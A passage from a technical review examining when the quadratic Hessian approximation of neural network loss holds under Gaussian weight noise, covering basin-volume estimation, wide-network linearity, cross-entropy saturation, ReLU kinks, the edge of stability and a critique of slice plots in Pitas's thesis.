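The logarithm of this expression has derivative (d − 1)/r − r/σ², which is zero at r = σ√(d − 1). Its second derivative there is −2/σ², so near the peak the distance is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation σ/√2, whatever d is. With a million weights and σ = 0.01, samples lie at a distance of about 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. Samples rarely fall near the centre, even though the density is highest there, because that region has almost no volume.

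Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2019), in *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*, call this shell a soap bubble and blame it for the poor performance of a common form of variational inference, which gives every weight its own independent Gaussian. Samples lie far from the centre and from one another, which makes the gradients used in training very noisy. Farquhar and colleagues kept the random directions but drew the distance from a distribution that peaks at zero. On a medical imaging task with about 15 million weights, the ordinary method scored 63.6% on a measure where chance is 50%, and their version scored 94.3%. Ad hoc adjustments raised the ordinary method's score to 93.9%, so the shell makes training harder but does not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues derived the distance σ√d for an isotropic Gaussian and assumed that the pattern carries over to the unequal variances that training produces.

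For an isotropic q, random slices are the right ones to draw, because a sample from q is a random direction multiplied by a nearly fixed length. The expected loss is therefore the average height of random slices at r = σ√d. In the million-weight example, each slice gives the quadratic rise to within 22%, and averaging 100 of them would reduce the error to about 2%. The slices have to extend as far as the shell, because a parabola that fits the loss out to r = 1 may not fit it at r = 10.

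### Where a Laplace posterior puts its samples

The Laplace approximation has a standard deviation of 1/√(n·h_i + γ) along the i-th eigenvector. For the same million-weight Hessian, with n = 50,000 examples and a prior precision of γ = 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.00045 in each of the ten stiff directions and 0.010 in the flat directions, about 22 times larger. Samples again lie at a distance of about 10, and nearly all of that distance comes from the flat directions.

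An isotropic displacement of length 10 has a typical component of 0.01 along every eigenvector, stiff or flat. That matches the posterior's width in the flat directions but is 22 times too large in the stiff ones. Shortening the displacement to 0.45 corrects the stiff directions but makes the component 22 times too small in the flat ones. No single length suits both, and if the eigenvalues are spread smoothly over many orders of magnitude, any one length is wrong for even more directions.

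At a distance of 10, the surrogate rises by 0.100 on average along an isotropic direction, and the ten stiff directions supply half of that rise. For a Laplace sample at the same distance, it rises by only 0.050, of which the stiff directions supply 0.0001. Because posterior widths shrink as curvature grows, the predicted rise for an isotropic displacement is always at least as large as for a posterior displacement of the same mean squared length. The loss along an isotropic slice can therefore depart from its parabola because of higher-order terms in stiff directions that the posterior hardly enters. Conversely, a large quadratic rise from the stiff directions can mask a departure in the flat ones.

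One can test the surrogate at the right lengths by drawing δ from the Laplace approximation and plotting the loss along δ. In the example, these posterior slices would have curvatures close to 0.0010, half the isotropic value, and would agree with one another to about 0.1%. Agreement among slices therefore doesn't show that they point in the relevant directions. Even posterior slices test the surrogate only where the posterior mass would lie if the surrogate were right.

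### Measuring volume along random rays

Isotropic directions can be badly misleading when used to measure a volume. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) set out to measure the region of weight space in which a network behaves like a given trained one. They compared the two networks using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their outputs, averaged over a set of inputs. Lu and Ni also used this divergence for quantised models. The region contains every point reachable from the trained weights in a straight line without the average divergence exceeding a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats.

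The procedure, which adapts an earlier estimator of basin volume, draws a random unit vector u and searches along it for the distance r(u) at which the cost reaches the cutoff. Repeating this for k directions gives an estimate of the volume:

volume ≈ (volume of the unit ball in d dimensions) × (1/k) ∑ r(u_j)^d

Some weights, such as those attached to pixels that are blank in every test image, have no effect, which makes the volume infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each ray by the Gaussian or uniform distribution used to initialise the network. The weighted volume is the probability that a randomly initialised network would already behave like the trained one.

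The plain estimator is unbiased, and yet it is almost certain to be far too low. For a quadratic cost the region is an ellipsoid. If its half-axes are R_i, the distance to the boundary along u satisfies

1/r(u)² = ∑ u_i²/R_i²

In high dimensions the variation in the u_i² averages out, so 1/r² is close to the mean of 1/R_i². The squared radius along a typical ray is therefore close to the harmonic mean of the R_i². The volume is proportional to the product of the R_i, so it depends on the geometric mean of the R_i², which is never smaller than their harmonic mean.

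Suppose half of the ellipsoid's axes have radius R = 1 and the other half have R = 10. The harmonic mean of the squared radii, 1 and 100, is 1.98, so a typical ray has length 1.41. The geometric mean of the squared radii is 10, so a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid has radius 3.16. These two lengths differ by a factor of 2.25, and the corresponding volumes differ by that factor to the power d. In 1,000 dimensions, the volume estimated from a typical ray is therefore too low by a factor of about 10^352. A point drawn uniformly from inside this ellipsoid has 99% of its squared length in the long half of the axes, compared with 50% for an isotropic direction. Roughly one random direction in 10^350 is tilted far enough toward the long axes to make up the missing volume.

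Physicists met the same difficulty with regions that are not ellipsoids. Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016), in *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*, studied packings of 32 soft spheres, where each packing is a point in a 93-dimensional space. For disordered packings, most of a basin's volume lay at distances where only about 10^−30 of the points at that distance belonged to the basin. They measured the volumes with random walks confined to the basin, because isotropic sampling would not have reached those parts.

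Raising radii to the power d also magnifies small scatter among them. In the million-weight example, slice curvatures agree to 22%, but the corresponding volumes have a standard deviation of almost 49,000 orders of magnitude. The largest of the k samples therefore determines the average almost entirely. Large overestimates are rare, however, because by Markov's inequality an unbiased positive estimator exceeds the truth by a factor of 10^m with probability at most 10^−m. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat every estimate as a lower bound and prefer the method that gives the largest estimate.

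Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used the plain estimator to compare minima found with training sets of different sizes. They acknowledge that the largest radius dominates the result, but argue that relative volumes are still usable because the differences between minima exceed the errors. Their trends looked the same with 50 directions as with 500, but the estimates could still share a bias, because all 500 directions are likely to miss the long axes. The estimator would give a ball with R² = 2 in every direction a slightly larger volume than the two-radius ellipsoid above, although in 1,000 dimensions the ball's volume is smaller by a factor of about 10^350. Their ranking may still be correct, but it is based on something close to average curvature.

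### Sampling the flat directions more often

Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimator by drawing more rays in flat directions and correcting for the change in sampling. They multiply each isotropic vector by a preconditioner P, a matrix with determinant 1, before normalising it. If the cost were exactly quadratic, setting P proportional to H^(−1/2) would turn the ellipsoid into a ball, and a single ray would give the exact volume. Under a flat prior, the vectors H^(−1/2)u point in the same directions as samples from the Laplace approximation. The preconditioned estimator therefore compares isotropic and posterior directions on real networks.

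They tested three networks: a small fully connected network with 4,810 weights on handwritten digits, a version of the image classifier ConvNeXt Atto with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and the language model Pythia 31M. They could compute the full Hessian only for the smallest. For the other two, they used the optimiser Adam's running averages of each weight's squared gradients in place of the Hessian's diagonal.

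For ConvNeXt and Pythia, the Adam preconditioner gave clearly larger estimates with less scatter. These estimates were several standard deviations above most of the samples drawn without preconditioning, so drawing more isotropic rays would not have matched them. For Pythia 31M, the estimated chance that a random initialisation falls within 0.01 nats of the trained model is one in 10^360,000,000, or about 12 powers of ten per weight. The estimates fell during training. They were also smaller for a ConvNeXt that Scherlis and Belrose had deliberately trained to do badly on held-out images than for the normally trained one, with or without preconditioning. These comparisons all use lower bounds, so they show that the estimate depends on some property of the network, but not how close it is to the true volume.

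### Quadratic scaling and the failure of the full Hessian

Two of the results bear directly on the surrogate, and only the one about the cutoff supports it. If the cost is quadratic, every radius grows as the square root of the cutoff, and the volume grows as the cutoff to the power d/2. For Pythia 31M, the estimates followed that power law over a wide range of cutoffs. The Adam preconditioner began to fail only at cutoffs of 10 nats and above, where the model has lost nearly all its ability to predict text. For ConvNeXt, the law held for cutoffs from 10^−5 to 10^−2 and broke down at 10^−6 because of limited numerical precision.

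Scherlis and Belrose note that this clean exponent conflicts with work on the local learning coefficient, which describes the same scaling as the cutoff shrinks to zero and is below d/2 in practice. They suggest that the divergence from the trained network may be less degenerate than the training loss, or that the Gaussian weighting may limit the contribution of the flattest directions. They propose to test the second explanation by moving the weighting into the cost function as a quadratic term.

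The rays themselves provide another explanation for the power law. Suppose that half of 1,000 directions each add ½x² to the loss and the other half each add x⁴. The true volume grows as the cutoff to the power 3d/8. Moving a distance r along an isotropic ray raises the loss by about r²/4 + 3r⁴/2000, and the quadratic term is larger until the total increase reaches about 80. At small cutoffs the measured exponent would therefore be d/2, even though half of the directions have no quadratic term. The power law is good evidence that the loss is quadratic along typical rays, but much weaker evidence about the flat directions taken separately.

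The unfavourable result comes from the small digits network, where Scherlis and Belrose compared preconditioners using 3,000 rays for each. Preconditioning with the full Hessian, in theory the best choice, gave estimates very close to those with no preconditioning. The diagonal of the Hessian did much better, and so did two approximations to it, one of them from Adam. Scherlis and Belrose call the full Hessian's failure surprising and suggest that it may be a form of overfitting, in which the directions that are flattest at the trained weights are slightly misaligned with the directions in which the region extends farthest. But they doubt this explanation, because it doesn't make clear why restricting the preconditioner to the axes of individual weights should help so much.

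Their tuning is consistent with misalignment. To keep P finite, they divided by √|h| + ε instead of √|h| and chose the ε that gave the largest volume. The best value was 0.01 for the diagonal and 0.1 for the full Hessian, which treats all eigenvalues far below 0.01 almost alike. Relying more heavily on the smallest eigenvalues made the estimates worse. The blank pixels may explain the diagonal's advantage. Changing a weight attached to a blank pixel has no effect at any distance, and its diagonal entry is zero. The full Hessian also has zero curvature there, but it treats combinations of active weights the same way when their effects cancel only close to the trained network. Those combinations seldom point along a single weight, so the diagonal does not single them out.

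In the million-weight example, tilting a flat direction by only 0.2 degrees toward a stiff one doubles the curvature along it. The Hessian at the trained weights can give the flat directions exactly at that point, but if the eigenvectors turn farther out, those directions may no longer be flat where the loss reaches the cutoff.

Huang and colleagues saw flat directions change in this way in their recurrent network. They moved away from the trained weights in steps confined to the flattest eigenvectors, correcting the weights after each step to restore the original outputs. They repeated the walk, recomputing the eigenvectors every 5, 20 or 50 steps, or never. More frequent recomputation always kept the loss lower, and with large steps it was necessary to keep the loss from blowing up. This supports the misalignment explanation only indirectly, because their walks follow bent paths rather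 than straight rays and they used a different network.

Comparing the estimate with the true volume would help settle the question. Scherlis and Belrose suggest finding the true volume with a much slower method that explores the region by noisy gradient descent. They developed the estimator at the research group EleutherAI, which later found it uncompetitive for detecting misaligned models and anomalous inputs and has no current plans to continue the work.

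## What makes a network's loss quadratic, or not

A network's weights determine its outputs, and the outputs determine the loss. The quadratic surrogate is exact if the outputs are linear in the weights and the loss is quadratic in the outputs. Networks violate these conditions in several ways, and for most of these violations we can determine whether the surrogate overestimates or underestimates the loss.

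### Squared error and linear outputs

A model with one weight θ, output θx and squared error ½(θx − y)² has a mean loss of 0.05 + 1.25(θ − 1.4)² on two training examples, x = 1 with target 1 and x = 2 with target 3. This loss has no higher-order terms, so adding zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 10 to θ raises the expected loss by exactly 125, as the surrogate predicts. Squared error is also quadratic in the last-layer weights of a deep regression network if the other layers stay fixed and no nonlinearity follows the last layer, because the outputs are then linear in those weights.

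Now let the output bend. For one example with residual r, suppose a displacement δ changes the output by a + b, where a is linear in δ and b is quadratic. The loss rises by

r(a + b) + ½(a + b)²

The surrogate keeps ra, rb and ½a², and omits ab + ½b². The product ab is cubic in δ, so it averages to zero under a centred Gaussian, while ½b² is never negative. With squared error and outputs quadratic in the weights, the surrogate therefore never overestimates the expected loss, and underestimates it whenever b is non-zero. The two-layer linear network from the earlier section, with its extra ½mσ⁴, is an example.

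When a network's output levels off, the quadratic approximation can overestimate the loss. For example, if the output is tanh θ and the target is 0, the loss ½ tanh²θ never exceeds ½, but its quadratic approximation around θ = 0, ½θ², grows without limit. Squaring the output multiplies its cubic term, −θ³/3, by its linear term, θ, which makes the true loss lower than the approximation by θ⁴/3 to leading order.

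### Width

Some networks approach the linear case simply by being large. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, showed that certain very wide networks become linear functions of their weights within a ball of any fixed radius. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, illustrate the mechanism with one hidden layer of m units:

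f(x) = (1/√m) ∑ a_j φ(w_j x)

Here φ is a smooth activation function, and the a_j and w_j start as independent draws from N(0, 1). The derivative with respect to w_j is a_j φ′(w_j x) x/√m. These m derivatives are each of order 1/√m, so the length of the gradient does not depend on the width. The second derivatives with respect to the w_j form a diagonal matrix with entries a_j φ″(w_j x) x²/√m, and the largest entry shrinks about as √(log m/m). Over a fixed distance, the output therefore becomes closer to linear in the w_j as the width grows, while its slope stays about the same size. Going from 100 hidden units to 10,000 reduces the largest second derivative by a factor of about seven.

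Theorists call this the tangent-kernel regime. The tangent kernel of two inputs is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at those inputs. It stays constant during training if the outputs are linear in the weights. Liu and colleagues stress that width alone does not guarantee a constant kernel. A nonlinear last layer prevents the kernel from staying constant, so Plenk and colleagues treat the softmax as part of the loss and apply the theory to the outputs before it.

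The fixed distance is essential because a Gaussian with the same noise on every weight reaches farther as the network grows. The two-layer linear network, for example, has output (1/√m) ∑ a_j b_j. If its weights have typical size 1 and fit the target exactly, independent noise of variance σ² on every weight raises the expected loss by about σ² + ½σ⁴. The quadratic surrogate includes only the σ² term, so its error relative to its prediction is ½σ² at any width. If we instead fix the typical length of the displacement at R, each of the 2m weights has noise variance σ² = R²/(2m). The relative error is then R²/(4m), which vanishes as the network widens.

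In this example, the surrogate's accuracy depends on the size of the noise relative to a typical weight. Noise a tenth as large as the weights gives an error of 0.5%, and noise as large as the weights gives 50%. If a Laplace approximation's prior matches the spread of the weights, its noise is as large as the weights in every direction that the data leave undetermined. The theorems about wide networks do not cover displacements that large.

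Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, measured how width changes the effect of random displacements on trained networks. They trained pairs of fully connected networks on two sets of small greyscale images, and pairs of convolutional networks (VGG-11 and ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10, with a different random start for each network in a pair. They then moved one network of each pair in a random direction, as far as the distance between the two. When the networks were modestly wider, this hardly changed the test loss or accuracy. Weight decay kept the distance between the two networks from growing much with width, so each weight moved less in a wider network. The loss was thus nearly flat along random lines of that length, which leaves little room for a quadratic approximation to overestimate or underestimate it there, but does not show how the loss behaves farther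 out.

Moving the weights the same distance toward the other trained network has a different effect. Ito and colleagues propose that when the weights of two wide networks are mixed in proportions λ and 1 − λ, the output of layer k is λ^k times the first network's plus (1 − λ)^k times the second's. At the midpoint of a four-layer network without normalisation, the output would be an eighth of the average of the two networks' outputs, whereas a network linear in its weights would give the average itself. Their main check was cosine similarity, which ignores scale, but they also had to rescale the mixed networks' outputs before the loss came down. A wide trained network can therefore be insensitive to random displacements of its weights and still be far from linear along a particular displacement of the same length.

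### Expansions beyond the linear term

*Beyond Linearization* (Bai and Lee, 2020) tries to describe networks outside the tangent-kernel regime by keeping more terms of the outputs' Taylor expansion. It compares the sizes of these terms for a network with one hidden layer of m units. If training moves each unit's weights by about m^(−1/2), the linear term is of order 1 and the higher-order terms vanish as m grows. If the moves are of order m^(−1/4) and have random signs, the linear contributions mostly cancel, but the quadratic ones do not, because they involve squares. The linear term is then only of order m^(−1/4), and the quadratic term can be of order 1. Which term dominates therefore depends on the pattern of the displacement as well as its length.

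Bai, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Taylorized Training*, tested such expansions on CIFAR-10 with four convolutional classifiers that reached accuracies between 82% and 92% under ordinary training. They expanded each network's outputs around its initial weights to order one, two, three or four, and trained each expansion as they would a network. The first-order (linear) expansions were typically 30 to 40 percentage points less accurate than the full networks. The fourth-order expansions came within 10 points for the plain convolutional networks and 13 for the residual ones. They also proved that, for a wide two-layer network of width m, the error of the order-k expansion shrinks as m^(−k/2).

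These expansions are taken around the initial weights, while the surrogate is taken around the trained ones. Training can move the weights far outside the network's initial linear regime, and the network can still be nearly linear over the region that q covers around θ*. The failure of linearised training therefore doesn't refute the surrogate, but it removes one argument for it, that practical networks are wide enough to be linear throughout the relevant region of weight space.

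### Confident predictions

Cross-entropy is not quadratic in the outputs, so the surrogate has an error even if the network is exactly linear in its weights. Plenk and colleagues face this problem at infinite width, where they can describe the distribution of trained networks as Gaussian only after linearizing the gradient of the loss.

With two classes, the loss on one example is ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin, a number that is positive when the network favours the correct label. Suppose an example has margin 10, and noise in the weights gives the margin a standard deviation of 5. The second derivative of ℓ is

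ℓ″(z) = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))²

At z = 10 this is 0.0000454. The surrogate therefore predicts a rise of ½ × 0.0000454 × 25 = 0.00057.

The true rise can be calculated by splitting the loss into the sum of max(0, −z) and log(1 + e^(−|z|)). For a Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 5, the first part has mean 5φ(2) − 10Φ(−2) = 0.0425, where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. The second part is a narrow peak around z = 0 with area π²/6. Multiplying this area by the density of z at zero, 0.0108, gives a mean of about 0.018, and allowing for the change in density across the peak raises it to 0.020. The expected loss is therefore 0.0625, compared with 0.00005 without noise. The surrogate underestimates the rise by a factor of about 110.

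More than three quarters of the rise in loss comes from the 2.3% of draws in which the noise makes the network favour the wrong label. The loss is almost flat at the trained weights, and the quadratic surrogate assumes the same small curvature everywhere. The true curvature reaches 0.25 at z = 0, and its average over the noise is 0.013, about 280 times its value at the trained weights.

For small noise, the fourth derivative, ℓ″(1 − 6ℓ″), determines the sign of the error. It is positive when ℓ″ is below 1/6, which happens when the network gives the correct label a probability above 0.79 or below 0.21. The surrogate then underestimates the loss. Between those probabilities it overestimates the loss, as it did for the one-weight classifier whose predicted probability was 0.75.

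### Perfect fits and weight decay

Training that fits every example perfectly makes the problem worse, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the margins grow. At a margin of 20 with the same noise, the true rise is 0.00013, and the surrogate's prediction is about 4,900 times smaller. The curvature at the centre falls as e^(−z), much faster than the chance that the noise makes the margin negative. In a method that picks its covariance from the Hessian, such an example will therefore place almost no limit on the noise.

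Training on separable data also does not converge by itself. In *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) studied fully connected and residual networks trained indefinitely with cross-entropy. They proved that the weights diverge if the tangent kernel stays well conditioned on the training examples, and deduced that at any finite width the kernel cannot stay close to its infinite-width limit throughout training. With squared error, the kernel does stay close if the network is wide enough.

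Weight decay gives the loss a minimum at finite weights. The earlier classifier, which has one weight w and ignores its input, shows the effect when trained on 1,000 examples that all have the label "yes". Without a prior, the loss keeps falling as w grows. With prior precision γ, training stops where 1000/(1 + e^w) = γw. For γ = 0.0045, this happens at w = 10. The Laplace approximation then has a standard deviation of 4.5, and the true expected rise in loss under it is 0.034, about 76 times the surrogate's prediction. For γ = 1, training stops at w = 5.2, the standard deviation is 0.40, and the surrogate's prediction is only 4% too low. Stronger weight decay makes the surrogate more accurate here because it keeps the margin where the loss still has measurable curvature and because it narrows the Gaussian.

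Label smoothing, which sets the target probability to a value such as 0.95 instead of 1, also puts the minimum of the loss at a finite margin. For a target of 0.95, that margin is 2.9. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 then raises the expected loss by 0.91, but the surrogate predicts an increase of 0.59. This error is still serious, but much smaller than a factor of 110.

Plenk and colleagues tested both remedies on a four-layer network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. The tangent kernel diverged during training with ordinary labels but converged with label smoothing, though to a value far from its initial one. A mild penalty on the distance from the initial weights kept the kernel almost constant, even in a fairly narrow network. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights toward zero instead, so this result does not directly apply to it.

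### Units that switch on and off

Near a ReLU's kink, a Taylor expansion describes only the side where the trained weights lie. Take the loss ½ ReLU(θ − 0.1)² at θ* = 0. Every derivative there is zero, so the surrogate predicts no rise in loss, and no higher-order expansion would do better. Under noise of standard deviation σ = 1, the true expected loss is

½ [(1 + 0.1²) Φ(−0.1) − 0.1 φ(0.1)] = 0.21

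The error depends on how large the noise is relative to the distance to the kink. At σ = 0.05, the kink is two standard deviations away and the expected loss is only 0.000007.

When a unit is active at the trained weights, the surrogate instead overestimates the rise in loss. For ½ ReLU(θ + 0.1)², the curvature at θ* = 0 is 1, so the surrogate predicts a rise of 0.50 at σ = 1. The true expected rise is 0.29, because the loss goes flat once the unit switches off. For the sum of the two losses, the surrogate's prediction and the true expected rise are both exactly 0.50. In a real network, each combination of unit and training example has its own kink. Errors can cancel if about as many combinations are close to switching on as are close to switching off, but the theorems on width don't settle whether training produces that balance. Plenk and colleagues, like Bai and Lee, require smooth activation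 functions.

Ito and colleagues argue that ReLU layers act almost linearly in wide networks. They prove that for two independent Gaussian vectors u and v in high dimensions, ReLU(u + v) and ReLU(u) + ReLU(v) have a cosine similarity of about 0.93. The similarity was higher in their widest trained networks, because each network used few units and different networks used different ones. But at a cosine of 0.93, the best rescaling of one vector still differs from the other by 37% of the other's length. This near-linearity also weakened markedly in the convolutional networks when they cut weight decay from 0.003 to 0.0001.

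### Growth slower than quadratic

*Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (Ma, Kunin and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known direct observation against the surrogate. They trained VGG11 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and DenseNet121 on 100 images from each of 50 CIFAR-100 classes, using full-batch gradient descent until the loss stopped falling or fell very slowly. They suppose that the weights were by then oscillating around a minimum. For each network, they plotted the loss along the gradient at one point on the training path. In all three plots, the loss was convex near the minimum and grew more slowly than a parabola. Second differences of the plotted values, which would be constant for a parabola, fell with distance from the minimum.

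Ma and colleagues also plotted VGG11's loss over a wider range. Along both the gradient and a random direction, the minimum lay in a small, sharp well inside a much larger and flatter one. They conclude that the Taylor expansion is valid only within a very small radius. A parabola fitted at the bottom of the small well would greatly overestimate the loss in the large one.

Their experiments with the learning rate, the step size of gradient descent, are consistent with this. On a quadratic loss with one minimum, lowering the learning rate changes how fast training converges but not where. But three VGG11 runs whose learning rates were lowered at epochs 250, 300 and 350 moved in very different directions.

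The loss can grow slower than quadratic along the gradient even though saturation makes the loss of confident examples grow faster than quadratic, because different examples dominate. The sharpest directions plausibly get their curvature from examples near the decision boundary, where the curvature of the cross-entropy is close to its maximum and can only fall. Isotropic noise also affects the confident examples, whose curvature can only rise at first. Saturation at low noise and levelling off at high noise would explain why the average curvature in Ju and colleagues' ResNet-18 measurements first increased and then decreased.

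### The edge of stability

Ma and colleagues used slow growth to explain the edge of stability, a puzzling behavior of gradient descent that an exactly quadratic loss could not produce. In this behavior, the largest curvature of a network's loss tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there, while the loss oscillates but continues to fall over longer periods. On a quadratic loss of curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so if h exceeds 2/η, the distance grows at every step and training diverges.

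Suppose that a one-dimensional loss is symmetric and its curvature falls steadily to zero away from the minimum. Ma and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a learning rate η above the threshold ends up jumping between two points ±x from almost every starting point. The slope at x divided by x equals 2/η. For the loss log cosh x, whose curvature at the minimum is 1, a learning rate of 2.5 gives jumps between 0.89 and −0.89. On the loss's quadratic approximation, ½x², the same learning rate would multiply the distance from the minimum by 1.5 at every step. At ±0.89, this approximation is 12% higher than the loss.

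Later theory has weakened the inference from stable oscillation to slow growth. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, works out when gradient descent can alternate between two points near a minimum. In one dimension, the answer depends on

Q = L⁗/6 − (L‴)²/(2h)

where L‴ and L⁗ are the third and fourth derivatives of the loss at the minimum. If Q is negative, the alternation appears just above the threshold. A negative fourth derivative is enough, as in the explanation by Ma and colleagues, but so is a large third derivative of either sign. The loss then rises more slowly than the parabola on one side and faster on the other, and the centre of the oscillation shifts toward the flatter side.

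The two kinds of evidence can conflict because the third derivative drops out of the expected loss. One example is the smallest two-layer linear network, with loss ½(ab − 1)² and trained weights a = b = 1. Along the diagonal a = b, at distance t from the minimum, the loss is t² + 0.71t³ + 0.125t⁴. The fourth derivative is positive, but Q is −4. With a learning rate of 1.1, above the threshold of 1, gradient descent started near the minimum with a = b ends up alternating between about 0.81 and 1.12 for both weights. But under Gaussian noise the expected loss rises by σ² + ½σ⁴, more than the surrogate predicts.

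Reaching the threshold is even weaker evidence about the shape of the loss. Litman shows that a step d changes the loss by −(‖d‖²/2η)(2 − ηr), where r is a weighted average of the curvature along the step. If training does not diverge, the total change in loss is bounded, so r must be close to 2/η on average unless the steps shrink toward zero. This holds for any twice-differentiable loss. Only the fact that training keeps oscillating without diverging shows that the loss is not quadratic.

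It also shows this mainly along the sharpest directions, where a posterior is narrowest. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 50,000 examples, the threshold curvature is 20, and the Laplace approximation has a standard deviation of about 0.001 along a direction with that curvature. Gradient descent may oscillate over a much larger distance.

### Uneven training data

Ma and colleagues propose that uneven training data is one cause of the wells within wells. They construct a network of three ReLU units that share a single weight w. For a positive input x, the network outputs |xw| when |w| is below 1/x, and 1 otherwise. If every target is 0, the squared error on each example follows the parabola x²w² until it reaches 1, then stays there. The larger the input, the narrower and steeper the well.

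With three examples, x = 1, 10 and 100, the mean loss near the minimum is 3,367w². Once |w| passes 0.01, the largest input contributes a constant, and the mean loss becomes 33.7w² + ⅓. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the quadratic approximation gives an expected loss of 33.7, but the true value is 0.49. With many inputs spread evenly between 0 and C, the mean loss is a smooth curve, equal to C²w²/3 up to |w| = 1/C and 1 − 2/(3C|w|) beyond it.

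Uneven data cannot produce this effect in a linear model, because each example's loss is a parabola and a sum of parabolas is a parabola. The cap on each example's loss is essential, and Ma and colleagues built it into the network by hand. For deeper networks, they argue that multiplying an input by c has the same effect on the output of a k-layer ReLU network without biases as multiplying all the weights by c^(1/k). Two examples that share a target and differ only in length therefore have losses of the same shape at different scales. Standardising the data does not remove the differences in length, because it transforms every example the same way. The argument makes uneven data a credible cause, but Ma and colleagues did not test it by evening out the data for their three classifiers.

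### The direction of the error

The table gives the sign of the surrogate's error in the expected loss under a centred Gaussian. A real network usually meets several of these conditions at once, so errors of opposite sign can partly cancel.

| Condition | Surrogate's prediction | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, outputs linear in the weights | Exact | None |
| Squared error, outputs quadratic in the weights | Too little | The squared bend of the outputs |
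| Squared error, wide smooth network, displacement of fixed total length | Nearly exact | The bend shrinks with width |
| Two-layer linear network, noise in fixed proportion to the weights | Too little, at any width | The displacement lengthens as the network grows |
| Cross-entropy, two classes, probability of the correct label above 0.79 | Too little, often by a large factor | Curvature is higher nearer the decision boundary |
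| Cross-entropy, two classes, probability between 0.21 and 0.79 | Too much | Curvature falls away from the decision boundary |
| ReLU unit just short of switching on | Too little | The Hessian misses curvature beyond the kink |
| ReLU unit just short of switching off | Too much | The Hessian extends curvature past the kink |
| Uneven inputs, with a cap on each example's loss | Too much | The steepest examples stop contributing |
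| Gradient descent oscillating at the edge of stability | Either | Third derivatives affect the oscillation but not the average |

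## Checking the approximation along slices of the loss

The simplest test of the quadratic surrogate is to plot the loss along a few lines through the trained weights. Pitas relied on such plots for two premises of the usual argument, that slices of the loss look quadratic and that the distribution's mass lies in the region where they look quadratic. The test is convincing only if the lines run in the directions that matter and the parabola used for comparison is computed from the Hessian rather than fitted to the plotted loss.

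### Four slices and a shaded shell

The doctoral thesis *On Vacuous and Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pitas, 2020) repeats the 2019 experiments and adds their settings. The networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 300 units each for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 200 units each for CIFAR-10. Besides the ten-class tasks, Pitas used easier versions with the classes merged into five or two groups. Every version had 50,000 training examples. Pitas trained the networks on the cross-entropy until the loss stopped falling, which took 10 passes through the data for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10.

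For the two-class version of each dataset, Pitas drew four random directions v, normalised them, and plotted the training cross-entropy at θ* + tv for t from −200 to 200. The curves closely resembled parabolas around the minimum. Pitas shaded the shell radii relevant to the experiments, which are about √(λd) when each of the d weights has variance λ, and concluded that the posteriors concentrate where a quadratic approximates the loss well.

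Random slices through the same weights usually agree, so drawing only four is not the main weakness of the inference. Random slices are also the right ones to draw when q is isotropic, as it was in some of the experiments. The inference is weaker on three other points: how far out the shell lies, what a parabola-shaped curve implies about the Hessian, and what happens when q is not isotropic.

### How far out the shell lies

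Counting biases, the two-class network has 326,402 weights for MNIST and 655,202 for CIFAR-10. In the argument about the shell, Pitas puts the posterior variances between 0.01 and 1, which corresponds to radii from 57 to 571 for MNIST and from 81 to 809 for CIFAR-10. The settings for the individual experiments are narrower:

| Experiment | λ, MNIST | Radius, MNIST | λ, CIFAR-10 | Radius, CIFAR-10 |
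|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | 0.031 to 0.3 | 101 to 313 | 0.031 to 0.3 | 143 to 443 |
| Variational inference | 0.03 to 0.1 | 99 to 181 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 256 to 443 |
| Covariance computed from the Hessian | 0.00005 to 0.01 | 4 to 57 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 26 to 256 |

λ is the variance of q in the isotropic runs and the variance of the prior in the other two rows. The radii for variational inference are therefore accurate only if the fitted variances stay close to the prior's, as Pitas assumes. The radii in the last row are upper limits, because the Hessian can only shrink the prior's variances.

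If a normalised direction has length 1, t is the distance from the trained weights, and the plots cover isotropic variances up to 0.12 for MNIST and 0.061 for CIFAR-10. Several ranges in the table extend beyond these limits. This doesn't show that the figure is wrong, because its caption gives no numerical radii and Pitas does not define the normalisation.

The stated values of λ may also be standard deviations, although the formulas treat λ as a variance. If they are variances, the smallest isotropic radius for MNIST is 101. With the default initialisation of Keras, the software library used for these experiments, the MNIST network's weight vector would start with a length of about 27, so a displacement of 101 would be nearly four times as long. A network with that much noise should classify barely better than chance, yet Pitas obtained useful bounds on MNIST with isotropic noise. If the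 values are standard deviations, the isotropic radii run from 18 to 171 for MNIST and from 25 to 243 for CIFAR-10, and mostly fit inside the plots.

The ambiguity makes no difference for the MNIST runs that used the surrogate, because their radii are at most 57 on either reading, well inside the plotted range.

### A parabola with the wrong curvature

A slice can look like a parabola and still not have the curvature that the Hessian assigns to it. Suppose the loss along a line of unit direction is

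0.00005t² + 0.01(1 − exp(−t²/2)).

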